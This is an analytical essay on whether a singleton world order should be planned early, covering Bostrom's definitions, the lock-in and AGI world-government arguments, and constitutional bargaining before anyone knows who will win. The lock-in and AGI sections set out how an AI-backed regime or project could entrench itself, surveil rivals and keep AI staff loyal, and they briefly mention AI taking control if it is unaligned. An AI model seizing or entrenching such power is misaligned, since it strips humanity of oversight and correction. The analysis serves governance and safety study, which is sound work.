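# Whether to plan for a long-run singleton in advance, and how early specification affects mobilisation

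## What a singleton is and what planning for one would involve

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with a single member, and it is now a common term among people who study the long-run prospects of civilisation. The idea overlaps with the older one of world government, meaning political institutions with authority over all states, but a singleton need not be a government. If such an order is possible and might be permanent, it seems reasonable to ask whether people should work out in advance what it ought to look like or wait until circumstances force a choice. A clear description of the goal may attract supporters, but it may also divide them over the details or alert opponents.

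In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) names two powers that the agency at the top would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, which an empire that collects taxes but is threatened by a neighbour cannot do. It could also exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory, so a body that nobody could overthrow would still lack this power if it controlled nothing important.

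A singleton could take many forms. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would be a singleton. So would a superintelligent machine (one far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task) if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, which then dominates the world. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) adds a stable alliance of leading powers.

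Bostrom's stranger examples have nobody in charge. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values, in which case he would count the values and everyone who holds them, together, as the agency. A moral code could also enforce itself if it requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders are at a disadvantage, so even people who dislike the code have a selfish reason to adopt it. If everyone adopts it and it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide, Bostrom calls the result a singleton.

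This is a very loose use of the word "agency". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the concept, created by Pablo, requires only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent", which is probably the most natural reading. But such a broad definition makes planning harder, because people can draft a constitution for a world republic, while it is much less clear what it would mean to draft a convergence of values.

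A singleton could contain a huge variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. Its rule need not be heavy-handed, and a machine singleton might guarantee security in the background while its inhabitants hardly noticed it. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better by acting together but each party has reason to act alone.

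### Three hard cases

Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government. The UN is still far from being a singleton. In an editorial for the International Bar Association, Lewis (2026) lists Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's militarisation of the South China Sea and the American bombing of Iran among recent violations of the UN Charter. All three states are permanent members of the Security Council and can veto its decisions. In a research note on the Charter's origins, van der Merwe and Hadshar tentatively conclude that the veto was probably close to inevitable. If so, the UN could only be founded by exempting the states it would most need to restrain.

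The United Nations also lacks the second power, which includes effective control over taxation. The Toda Peace Institute's *From Reform to Reinvention* reports that the organisation faced a cash crisis in early 2026, with reserves that might run out by July, because the United States was withholding contributions it legally owed. An agency that controlled taxation would not depend on its largest member's willingness to pay. The United States had also launched a rival "Board of Peace", whose charter claimed a worldwide mandate to resolve conflicts.

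A dominant state with rivals is a harder case. From 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological or other lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Commenters on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, disagreed about whether the American monopoly qualified. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities early and replenishing its few bombs quickly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing some cities would not have crippled it.

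Nobody can test that, but the classification does not depend on it. Bostrom's first power is an ability, so an unused advantage might satisfy it while the advantage lasts. The second is effective control, which the United States lacked in 1946, since it did not control taxation or territory in the Soviet Union. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore best thought of as a means of creating a singleton. A state can have such an advantage, decline to use it and then lose it without a singleton ever existing.

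According to Bostrom, a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. If the colonies answered to the same authority, the government and colonies together would be a singleton. If they were so far away that neither side could affect the other, each could be a singleton in its own domain. A government's status therefore depends on whether anyone within reach has independent power, and a government that is a singleton today could stop being one if a colony broke away.

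In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Bostrom treats keeping control of space colonies as a technical problem. A singleton could give every colonising system a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws, require that any offspring share the desire, and make the checks stricter as technology improves. It could also delay colonisation until it was able to do this. Nobody knows whether such control could last for millions of years, but a plan for governing the Earth that doesn't address who may leave it would produce, at best, a temporary singleton.

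### The case for one and the main danger

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He wants a good one because a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve certain problems. One is arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. Another is a race to colonise space, in which competitors use up resources that nobody yet owns. The economist Robin Hanson built a model that predicts this outcome if there is no singleton. Bostrom also worries that evolutionary competition could gradually favour forms of life nobody would value.

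The remaining problem Bostrom discusses is extreme inequality. A single state, group or person might gain a decisive lead in technology and use it to harm everyone else or to take an enormous share of resources. He notes that the winner might then form a singleton, so the comparison in this case is between a singleton that the winner imposes and one that people create beforehand, with a fairer division of the benefits.

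The main danger of a singleton is that its failures would affect everyone. When a state is badly run, other states limit the damage. It may fall behind its competitors or be invaded, its people can emigrate, inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it, and its reformers can point to a neighbour where things go better. A bad singleton would have none of these protections. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* centres on the loss of exit. It argues that people who can move can "vote with their feet", and that a global state would leave them almost nowhere to go.

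Bostrom suggests, as a remedy, that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. That would help against stagnation and honest mistakes, but less against malice, since a singleton that turned bad would have little reason to maintain that variety. Bostrom also thinks that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could make a singleton perpetually stable, so a bad one might never end.

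He also lists some more ordinary disadvantages. Certain kinds of singleton would add layers of bureaucracy. Trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power could be very dangerous, and trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

### Will it happen, would it be good, and what should anyone promote?

People often confuse these three questions. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" concerns the first and holds that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely true than not. The hypothesis doesn't imply that a singleton would be good, since either a permanent dictatorship or a world republic would confirm it.

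Older writers on world government already treated whether a political union was desirable as a separate question from whether to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes how Immanuel Kant regarded a world republic as the ideal end of political progress, yet recommended a looser federation of free states for his own time, partly because he feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought a proposed federation of Europe perfectly rational, but believed that only a revolution could establish it, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

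Bostrom separates the questions most sharply at the end of his 2004 paper. He argues that if evolution is by default heading somewhere terrible, only a singleton could change its course. But even if this is the default, and a singleton is the only way to avoid ultimate catastrophe, he writes that what policies to promote now is "a separate question". Creating a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, such as the risk of a permanent global oppressive regime. A person could accept his whole argument and still think that today's institutions would build a bad singleton, or that openly pursuing one would start a war.

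Whether a singleton would be good affects the forecast of whether one will form, and that forecast affects what to promote. Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow if the coordination problems really require one and become more visible. If the costs outweigh the benefits, he thinks "enlightened resistance" may make one less likely. If some singleton will form regardless, it is pointless to argue for having none, and the only remaining choice is which kind to promote.

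### Degrees of planning

"Planning" covers activities with very different consequences. The mildest is private study, where a few people work through the possibilities. Bostrom's evolution paper began roughly this way, as a draft that circulated in May 2001, about three years before publication. Publishing a design goes further, because strangers can read it and react. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre's 1713 project for perpetual peace in Europe, for example, proposed a permanent congress and joint war against any member that defied its decisions. Advocacy is an attempt to get a plan carried out, as when the United World Federalists, founded in 1947, called for turning the UN into a federation with power over armaments. After that come binding commitment, such as a ratified treaty, and construction, which means assembling the courts, the revenue and the force.

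Plans for a singleton become much harder to reverse as they advance. A researcher can quickly drop a study, but states can leave a treaty only with some trouble, and by definition nobody can easily undo a finished singleton.

People can also specify different aspects of a singleton: that it should exist, what form it should take (a federation, a machine, an alliance), its constitution, or who controls it. In 1946, Albert Einstein called for a world government with a clear-cut constitution, approved by governments and nations, and with sole control of offensive weapons. He specified the form and one very important power, but said little about who would be in charge. H. G. Wells had been much more definite about this in 1901, when he imagined a "New Republic" under Anglo-American dominance.

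The later items can even be settled without the first. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The treaty would give the United States 52% of the votes, and major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if progress from there to superintelligence is fast enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage. The voting shares in what looks like a research consortium's charter would then be part of a world constitution, even though nobody had decided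 that the world should have one.

The same proposal shows that a reason to study something may not be a reason to campaign for it. Forethought holds only tentatively that an international project is feasible and desirable, and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. It is more confident that it is worth working out the best version of such a project, in case some event suddenly changes political opinion and leaders quickly set one up.

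Preparing a design for such a project can be worthwhile even when advocating the project is not. Let p be the chance that governments create the project anyway. Let G be its value if they have a good design to hand, H its value if they improvise, and A the value of whatever would happen otherwise. Ignoring the cost of the work, preparing a good design is worth p × (G − H), which does not depend on A. Advocacy that raises the chance by an amount d is worth d × (G − A). Suppose that A is 0, G is −10 and H is −50, so that the project is a bad idea even when well designed, and that p is 10%. Advocacy that adds five percentage points to the chance then loses half a unit, but the design work is worth 4 units, so an opponent of the project would have good reason to help with it.

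The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that designing a project does not make it more likely. Publishing a design might well make the project more likely, because the idea would look more practical. In this example, publication would cancel the gain if it raised the chance of the project from 10% to 50%. If the gap between the good design and the improvised one were narrower, a much smaller increase would cancel it.

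Binding commitment needs an even stronger argument, because the parties must believe that the terms are acceptable. Forethought is sure that many of its specifics are wrong, so its draft treaty is an interim arrangement that lasts for a stated period and leaves the permanent form open. The parties would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

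## The argument that the chance to choose may pass

If people could always build a good singleton later, there would be little reason to plan one now. They could wait until they understood the problems better. The main argument for starting early is that the opportunity may not last, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Only a singleton can prevent certain very bad outcomes.
2. After some point nobody will be able to form a good one, either because the world has become too scattered or because a different one has formed by default.
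3. Designing a good singleton, and agreeing on it, takes longer than the warning will allow.
4. So the work has to start before the need is plain.

The first two premises have attracted detailed arguments. The third has had much less attention, although the conclusion depends on it just as much.

### Premise 1: only a singleton can prevent some disasters

Bostrom's evolutionary argument starts from two imagined futures. In one, people have uploaded their minds to computers and learned to split them into modules that can connect to modules from other minds. An upload that rents a first-rate arithmetic module does better in business than one that does its own arithmetic. So uploads hand over more and more of what they do, eventually including their personal decisions, and the few who insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out. The economy might end up full of highly capable machinery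 but contain no conscious beings. In the other future, the workers remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because humour, love and art no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom calls beings that keep consciousness and such enjoyments "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He thinks the present is a poor guide to their prospects. Humans don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and they breed slowly, so the economy has been able to outgrow the population and make people richer. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days. No economy could keep up with that, so average income would fall until few could afford to make another copy. Under those conditions, an upload that spent resources on music would be at a disadvantage.

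This would be a disaster even if eudaemonic beings survived in the same numbers while more efficient competitors took nearly all the resources of space. Bostrom considers the hopeful possibility that play or poetry might remain useful as a signal of fitness, like the peacock's extravagant tail, which only a fit peacock can grow. But uploads need not reproduce sexually, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would supply the same information more efficiently.

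People might try to stop the ruthless types from appearing. Copying errors would be easy to eliminate, but minds could also change through learning or new combinations of modules, so a ban would have to cover most kinds of experiment. Some people alive today would also gladly give up their leisure for an advantage if they were uploads. Bostrom therefore prefers to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. He doubts that private spending would be enough, because everyone who wants such minds to exist in the distant future has a reason to let somebody else pay for them.

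A single country could introduce this tax, but it would then be less productive than its neighbours, and countries that cared only about output would outgrow the rest. A country that foresaw this might drop the tax before any other overtook it. A singleton has no competitors and can be inefficient without being overtaken, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. He doesn't claim to know that evolution will lead to a terrible outcome by default.

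The step from "a local power would fall behind" to "only a singleton can do it" leaves out some possibilities. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi) defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The historical model is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. A world government could prevent a repetition. Strong coordination among many independent powers could also prevent it in principle, as could a strong and lasting advantage of defence over attack, since a community that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors.

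Assadi's example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers there limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and each moved along one spot a day. They policed the system themselves. Governments have done something comparable by restricting CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. The example of defence is the Andaman Islanders, who could keep hunting and gathering as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them.

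These cases are encouraging but rather easy, because the fishers could watch one another and no state's survival depended on CFCs. A treaty against outsourcing would require each party to give up a growing economic advantage and trust that its rivals weren't cheating. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that suggests how hard that trust would be. Contestants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked correct but gave false results, and the winning program would certify an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead. Defence protects only what a community already holds, so the unclaimed resources of space would still go to whoever expanded fastest.

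Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound. The probability of an evolutionary future, leaving aside extinction and takeover by AI, is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

Suppose someone puts these at 70%, 60% and 70%. The product is about 29%, which is too high to ignore. But on the same invented figures, at least one of the other two remedies is available in 58% of the cases where there is no world government. People might fail to use it, but someone with these beliefs should not say that world government is the only remedy.

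Whether this refutes Bostrom depends on what counts as a singleton. His definition includes a stable alliance of leading powers, and Assadi admits that the line between world government and very strong coordination is fuzzy. For example, it is unclear whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789). An alliance that could hold back economic competition forever would probably qualify as a singleton. Under this definition, the first premise is close to true except where defence is strong, but it gives no reason to prefer a world state to an alliance.

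People who worry about nuclear weapons have had a similar disagreement. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, uses "nuclear one-worldism" for the view that these weapons require a revolutionary change in the political order. Its early supporters thought this meant a world state, whereas more recent ones advocate deep arms control and complete nuclear disarmament. Some reject a world state because they fear it would decay into totalitarian despotism.

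Deudney's own alternative is federal, and Jebari and Adler (2025) summarise it in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. States would continue to exist, but all would depend for their security on shared institutions that restrained the means of destruction. These institutions would demobilise weapons, keep them separated and slow their use, and several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use a weapon. No central body would collect the world's weapons.

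This is a serious alternative where the danger is war, because ensuring that nobody can act quickly and alone may be enough to prevent it. It would do little about Bostrom's outsourcing uploads, who needn't threaten anyone with a weapon. The first premise is therefore weakest for nuclear war, the danger that has made most people think about world government, and strongest for the uploads, which are a very speculative danger.

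### Premise 2: the opportunity may close

The simplest way for humanity to lose the chance to choose is to scatter across space. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the example of many independent groups sending waves of colonists in different directions, after which global coordination might be permanently impossible. The other way is for a bad or merely careless singleton to form first and endure.

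So far no regime has lasted for ever. Leaders die, their successors have other ideas, soldiers join rebellions and foreigners invade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to remove these sources of change. They use "lock-in" to mean an event that greatly narrows how some feature of the world could turn out in the long run. Their argument that a regime could lock in its values has three parts.

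A regime would first have to preserve its values in enough detail. A written constitution always leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new moral dilemma. A stored AGI that had discussed thousands of such cases with the founders, or an emulation of a founder's brain, could answer. The regime could keep copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. As the number of copies grows, the chance that random damage alters most of them falls exponentially.

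The regime would then need staff who kept following those values. AGI systems could do every essential job, but their values might drift as they learned new things. The regime could reset them often, run an unaltered copy of the original to judge difficult cases, or run several slightly different systems and take a majority vote. If a line of philosophical argument kept changing the systems' views, a sufficiently frightened regime could forbid it.

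Finally, the regime would have to survive its enemies. If it already dominated the world militarily and economically, it would have the resources to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space. The main exception is an alien civilisation, which might be stronger.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and third parts solid. They are less sure of the second, because nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, and nobody can rule out every source of drift. Even so, they think it more likely than not that people could build a society that stayed stable for trillions of years. They say little about whether anyone would want to build one. The third part also starts with a regime that has no serious rivals, so it explains how a singleton could last but not how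 one would arise.

The researcher Anders Sandberg found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so old age does not usually end a dictatorship. Automating the army and the police would probably do far more to prolong one than keeping the leader alive.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes further mechanisms. A regime that could design its future citizens to approve of it might not need to watch them. Lock-in might also happen without a dictator. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever receives them in the first allocation could keep them indefinitely, so a foolish rule for dividing up space might have permanent effects.

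MacAskill also argues that the point of no return could arrive early, because a world government would not need the technology for permanent rule at the start. A government that could make itself secure for only ten years might use those years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a regime achieves lock-in depends on how quickly the danger to it declines. If it has a 20% chance of falling in the first period and that chance halves each period, it has about a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely. If the chance stays at 20%, it has about an 11% chance of surviving even ten periods. Entrenchment helps the regime in both cases, but only the first case is lock-in. Past rulers who tightened their hold on power were mostly in the second. MacAskill expects this to change because AGI would give each generation of rulers much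 better tools than the last.

The first such regime might come from the first AGI project, through steps that MacAskill and Hadshar describe in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it will ultimately obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then speeds up AI research enough, a feedback process known as an intelligence explosion soon leads to superintelligence. With superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. It would then be up to the project whether to hand power back.

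The story depends on many conditions. People must be able to align AGI, since otherwise the AI might take control. Progress after AGI must be fast and last long enough to produce an overwhelming lead, and the project must be able to make that progress without relying on outsiders. Other powers must also fail to intervene in time. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over by force. Only foreign rivals could put pressure on a government project, by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make computer chips until it shared the model.

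A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain because it could include the entire chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside. Those countries might still take drastic action to stop it. Broad membership therefore makes a consortium both attractive as a world government and more likely to become one.

If the conditions fail, the choice may stay open for much longer. Assadi points out that several countries might grow explosively at about the same time, so that none could conquer the rest. MacAskill and Hadshar themselves say only that nobody can rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated intelligence explosion. Because the consequences would be so large, that is enough reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish the second premise.

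The first two premises are also in some tension. The technology that would let a dictator's constitution last would also let a treaty last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that powers with different values could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. MacAskill imagines two countries that align all their military and police AIs with a treaty and check each other's systems. This would be the kind of strong coordination that Assadi has in mind. Anyone who relies on durable AI institutions for the second premise should therefore be less sure that competition can end only under a single government.

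Assadi doubts that AIs will find it easy to verify one another's intentions, because their code may be almost as opaque to them as human brains are to humans. That may well be right, but a dictator would have a similar problem, since the scheme for preventing drift involves inspecting AI systems to see whether they are still loyal. The dictator would at least control how the systems were built, whereas parties to a treaty would have to negotiate this.

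### If a world state is coming anyway

Some theorists think a world state will form whether or not anybody plans it. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that individuals and groups struggle for recognition by others, while rivalry among states makes war steadily more destructive. Together these drive the world through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security, and finally a world state with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. The earlier stages are unstable because a state can always withdraw its recognition of others. In a draft from January 2003, Wendt guessed that the process would take less than 100 years. Jebari and Adler, citing the published article, give his guess as about 200. Wendt says the theory does not depend on the number.

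Jebari and Adler argue for a broader "world system of governance", meaning global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that people accept, and greatly help states to cooperate. They find support in three schools of international relations. Realists think that states put their own security first, and some believe that nuclear weapons have made states too vulnerable to do without a common power. Constructivists such as Wendt emphasise ideas and recognition. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until the world resembles the European Union. World trade rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022.

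The schools agree less than they appear to, because they are partly predicting different things. A world resembling the European Union might not be a singleton at all. Wendt himself says that liberal progress depends on institutions surviving and democracy spreading, which nobody can guarantee. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, expects none of this, because he thinks that powerful states use institutions for their own ends and that oceans make it too difficult for any army to dominate the globe. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans fairly well, since nuclear-powered fleets, drones and satellites have already extended the reach of armies. They leave the point about institutions for other liberals to answer.

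Wendt's critics dispute his claim that a world state is inevitable. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects on grounds of human agency. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* raises an objection that matters more here. If early events can send institutions down lasting and different tracks, it is hard to see why all the tracks should end in the same place. The second premise relies on such events. The belief that a world state is inevitable is compatible with the belief that the future depends on what happens first only if the first belief means no more than that some kind of world state will exist.

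If this much is true, planning could affect when the world state arrives and what it is like. Wendt agrees that the speed and the path are open. The date might matter a great deal. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed at that level until a world system of governance removed it, humanity would have an 83% chance of surviving until then if the system came in 100 years, but only a 69% chance if it came in 200. No real system would remove all the risk, so the benefit of speed would be somewhat smaller, and a bad system might introduce new dangers.

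Wendt's theory is oddly reassuring about what a world state would be like. He thinks that only a state which recognises everyone can be stable, because it takes effort to keep suppressing people who demand recognition. A despotic world state would eventually give way to a better one, so planning would only save some time and suffering. Lock-in by AI would undermine this reasoning. Automated police don't get tired of suppressing people or change sides, and the designed citizens MacAskill describes might never demand recognition. Planning what kind of world state to have is therefore most worthwhile if Wendt is right that one will form but wrong that the bad kinds can't last.

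### Premise 3: the work takes longer than the warning

Bostrom expects that support for a singleton could grow as coordination problems become more visible, which seems to undermine the third premise. The growth might be gradual, but he thinks a catastrophe could speed it up, and he notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came directly out of world wars. People who wait might therefore reach agreement when they need it.

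The history of nuclear weapons gives the gradual version little support. According to Deudney, revolutionary ideas dominated the debate from about 1945 to 1960, partly because many people expected a nuclear war unless the political order changed very soon. These ideas flourished before anyone had built large arsenals or understood what a nuclear war would do to the planet's ecology. Then the arsenals grew to tens of thousands of weapons, and nuclear one-worldism became marginal. It recovered somewhat from the mid-1980s, when scientists learned more about the ecological effects. So the danger increased enormously while support for the radical remedy mostly fell. People can apparently get used to a danger, or settle for a milder remedy such as deterrence.

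The same history is also a reason to distrust confident deadlines. The early one-worlders thought that time was about to run out, but decades later there has been no nuclear war. They may still have judged the risk correctly, since the world may have been lucky, and Deudney cites new historical evidence that war was more likely than the moderate schools believe. But a plan that made sense only if war was imminent would have been a mistake.

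The evidence on how long agreement takes favours the premise. Governments slowly negotiated bans on nuclear tests and on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed. The United States and the Soviet Union needed a series of treaties over several decades to reduce their nuclear arsenals substantially. Much of this arms control has broken down since about 2000, and the United States has withdrawn from several landmark treaties. All these agreements together were far less ambitious than a singleton would be.

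A catastrophe can make governments move faster, but it does not give them a good design. Two world wars produced only the League and the UN. The catastrophe also has to be one that civilisation survives, happen before the opportunity closes, and draw attention to the right problem. Bostrom's outsourcing uploads might never produce a shocking event. If an AGI project gained an overwhelming lead, the shock might be the lead itself, and by then outsiders would have little influence over what followed.

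How much warning people will have depends on which route to a singleton the world takes. If Wendt is right, they have a century or two and can probably do most of the work as they go. MacAskill thinks that after AGI the world could develop the relevant technologies within years or decades. That would leave little time for a treaty process as slow as nuclear arms control.

Even a fast change might leave time to finish the design afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a group need not decide everything at the beginning. It could make society secure in other ways and become confident about its values gradually, over hundreds of years. If so, the group would need much less than a full description of the final order in advance. It would still need a plan for protection against whoever is in charge during those centuries, which would be hard to design.

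### Premise 4: what would have to start early

People who begin only when the need is plain will finish too late if designing a good singleton and then agreeing on it takes longer than the warning they get. For example, if design takes 15 years, agreement takes 10 and the warning is 12, they finish 13 years late. If somebody has already done the design, they finish with two years to spare. But if the warning is only three years, they finish seven years late even with the design done.

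Early study can shorten D, but it may not do much for A. If Bostrom is right that support comes when the problems become salient, there is hardly anyone to agree with before then, and years spent seeking agreement may achieve little. The argument therefore supports early design work over a fairly wide range of warning times, but supports early agreement only if the warning will be very short and enough people are willing to commit themselves before it comes.

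Even the design work is worthwhile only if it can change the outcome. Assadi measures this as the probability that competition ruins the future if nobody tries to prevent this, minus the probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. Assadi suspects the difference is small. If competition has shaped history much more than deliberate decisions have, people should be sceptical that their own decisions will stop it. Like Bostrom, Assadi worries about global tyranny, and thinks promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. Some of the early work, such as finding ways to verify that AI systems obey a treaty, would help with either.

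MacAskill and Hadshar take the prospect of an accidental world government very seriously, but they favour an interim arrangement, like the one in Forethought's draft treaty, over completing a constitution now. This is because they think that designing the ideal world government for a time after AGI is very hard, and that people would do it much better later, with more thought and with AI to help them.

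## The argument for agreeing before anyone knows who will hold power

People who wait to design a world order will know more, but they may also know who will run it, which could make a fair agreement much harder to reach. A government that doesn't know whether it will win a race for dominance has a good reason to promise to share the benefits, but it has very little reason to do so once it has nearly won. Bostrom doesn't explain why a singleton created *ex ante*, before anyone has the lead, could share its benefits more equally. The best explanation comes from economists who study constitutions.

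### Real uncertainty and imagined ignorance

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan distinguish choosing an outcome from choosing a rule. A dairy farmer will probably oppose a cut in the support price of milk, because he would lose money. But he might support a general rule that stopped politicians from interfering with any price, since he would lose as a seller of milk but gain as a buyer of other things, and can't easily tell whether he would come out ahead. The more general a rule is, and the longer it will last, the harder it is for anyone to work out whom it favours. Behind this "veil of uncertainty", as Brennan and Buchanan call it, people tend to choose rules they could live with in any position.

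In one of their examples, a community considers letting one member, picked at random, decide who goes to prison and for how long. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, but nearly everyone would reject the plan, because the harm they might suffer under somebody else's arbitrary power far outweighs what they would gain from having it. That member's position resembles a singleton's, and a race for a decisive strategic advantage is a similar lottery, except that some people have a better chance of winning.

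The philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is better known. Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their class, talents or place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thinks they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and a guaranteed minimum of resources. A contributor to the online forum Liberty Matters (2013) explains that Rawls and Buchanan both think rules get their authority from being chosen under fair conditions, but Buchanan relies on people's real uncertainty instead of a formal veil. In Buchanan's approach, according to a post about Magna Carta on the economics site Econlib, a king still knows that he is king, and he and everyone else choose the rules they expect to serve them best, given all they know. Buchanan's standard example is liability for accidents, where hardly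 anyone can tell whether they will cause the next one or be hurt in it.

Only Buchanan's veil gives people a reason to agree early, because it consists of real uncertainty about who will hold power. While that uncertainty lasts, people have a selfish reason to accept fair terms. Rawls's veil is a thought experiment that anyone can carry out at any time, even after winning. It may show the winner what justice requires, but it gives the winner no selfish reason to comply.

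### A worked bargain

In a simple example, two powers compete for 100 units of resources. The winner takes 99 and the loser gets 1. Each power's utility (the value it places on its share) is the natural logarithm of the number of units it gets, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. An equal split gives each power a utility of ln 50, or about 3.91. If they are equally likely to win, competing gives each an expected utility of ½ ln 99 + ½ ln 1, or about 2.30, so both prefer to split.

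Now let one power put its own chance of winning at p. Competing is worth p × ln 99 to it, because ln 1 is zero, and this exceeds 3.91 once p is above about 85%. The smallest certain share that it would accept instead of competing is 99 to the power p:

| Chance of winning | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 units |
| 70% | 25 units |
| 85% | 50 units |
| 90% | 63 units |
| 99% | 95 units |

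Agreement is therefore still possible when one side is well ahead. A power with a 90% chance would settle for 63 units but reject an equal split, and a rival who shared that estimate would gladly take the other 37. If both powers put their own chances at 90%, however, each demands 63 of the 100 units, and they can't agree. So waiting for more information may lead to lopsided terms, or to no agreement if each side interprets the information in its own favour.

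This argument depends on each power valuing resources logarithmically. A power that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between an equal split and a 50% chance of everything, and would refuse the split at any better odds. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) assumes something closer to logarithmic value when it argues that the United States should want to share the benefits of superintelligence, since 80% of something very large is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. That seems right for anyone who mainly wants comfort and security, but less clearly right for someone who wants to fill the galaxies with as many happy people as possible and could use every unit. People who fight their way to the top of a state may also value power unusually highly, and so be less willing to share it.

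Powers could still accept a more modest bargain when they know much more about who will win. If they agree only that the winner will leave the loser 5 units instead of 1, the promise lowers the winner's utility by 0.04 and raises the loser's by 1.61. A power would favour this promise until it was about 97.5% sure of winning.

### Making promises while they are cheap

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Dafoe would like today's institutions to include the principles and mechanisms the world will need later, because the stakes are still relatively low. His example is a collective commitment to redistribute future wealth. Nobody knows who will have that wealth, and an extra dollar will matter less to those who have it.

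Dafoe also mentions a reason separate from the veil, which is that people discount the future. A politician who cares little about what happens in thirty years may agree to give up a fortune then in return for a little credit now. This relies on short-sightedness, but it might work even on leaders who were sure their own side would win.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask which aims people of any politics should give more weight than usual if superintelligence is coming. Since nobody is sure when or where it will arrive, or who will build it, they think most people would benefit from something like insurance, which would redistribute part of the gains. They extend the argument to power, since most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling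 none.

The payments can be a small share of the total. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would give everyone then alive $40,000 a year. Bostrom and his co-authors argue that whether an extremely rich state gives anything at all matters much more than whether it gives 0.1% or 10%. The 5-unit promise in the worked bargain is similarly attractive because it helps the loser a great deal and takes almost nothing from the winner.

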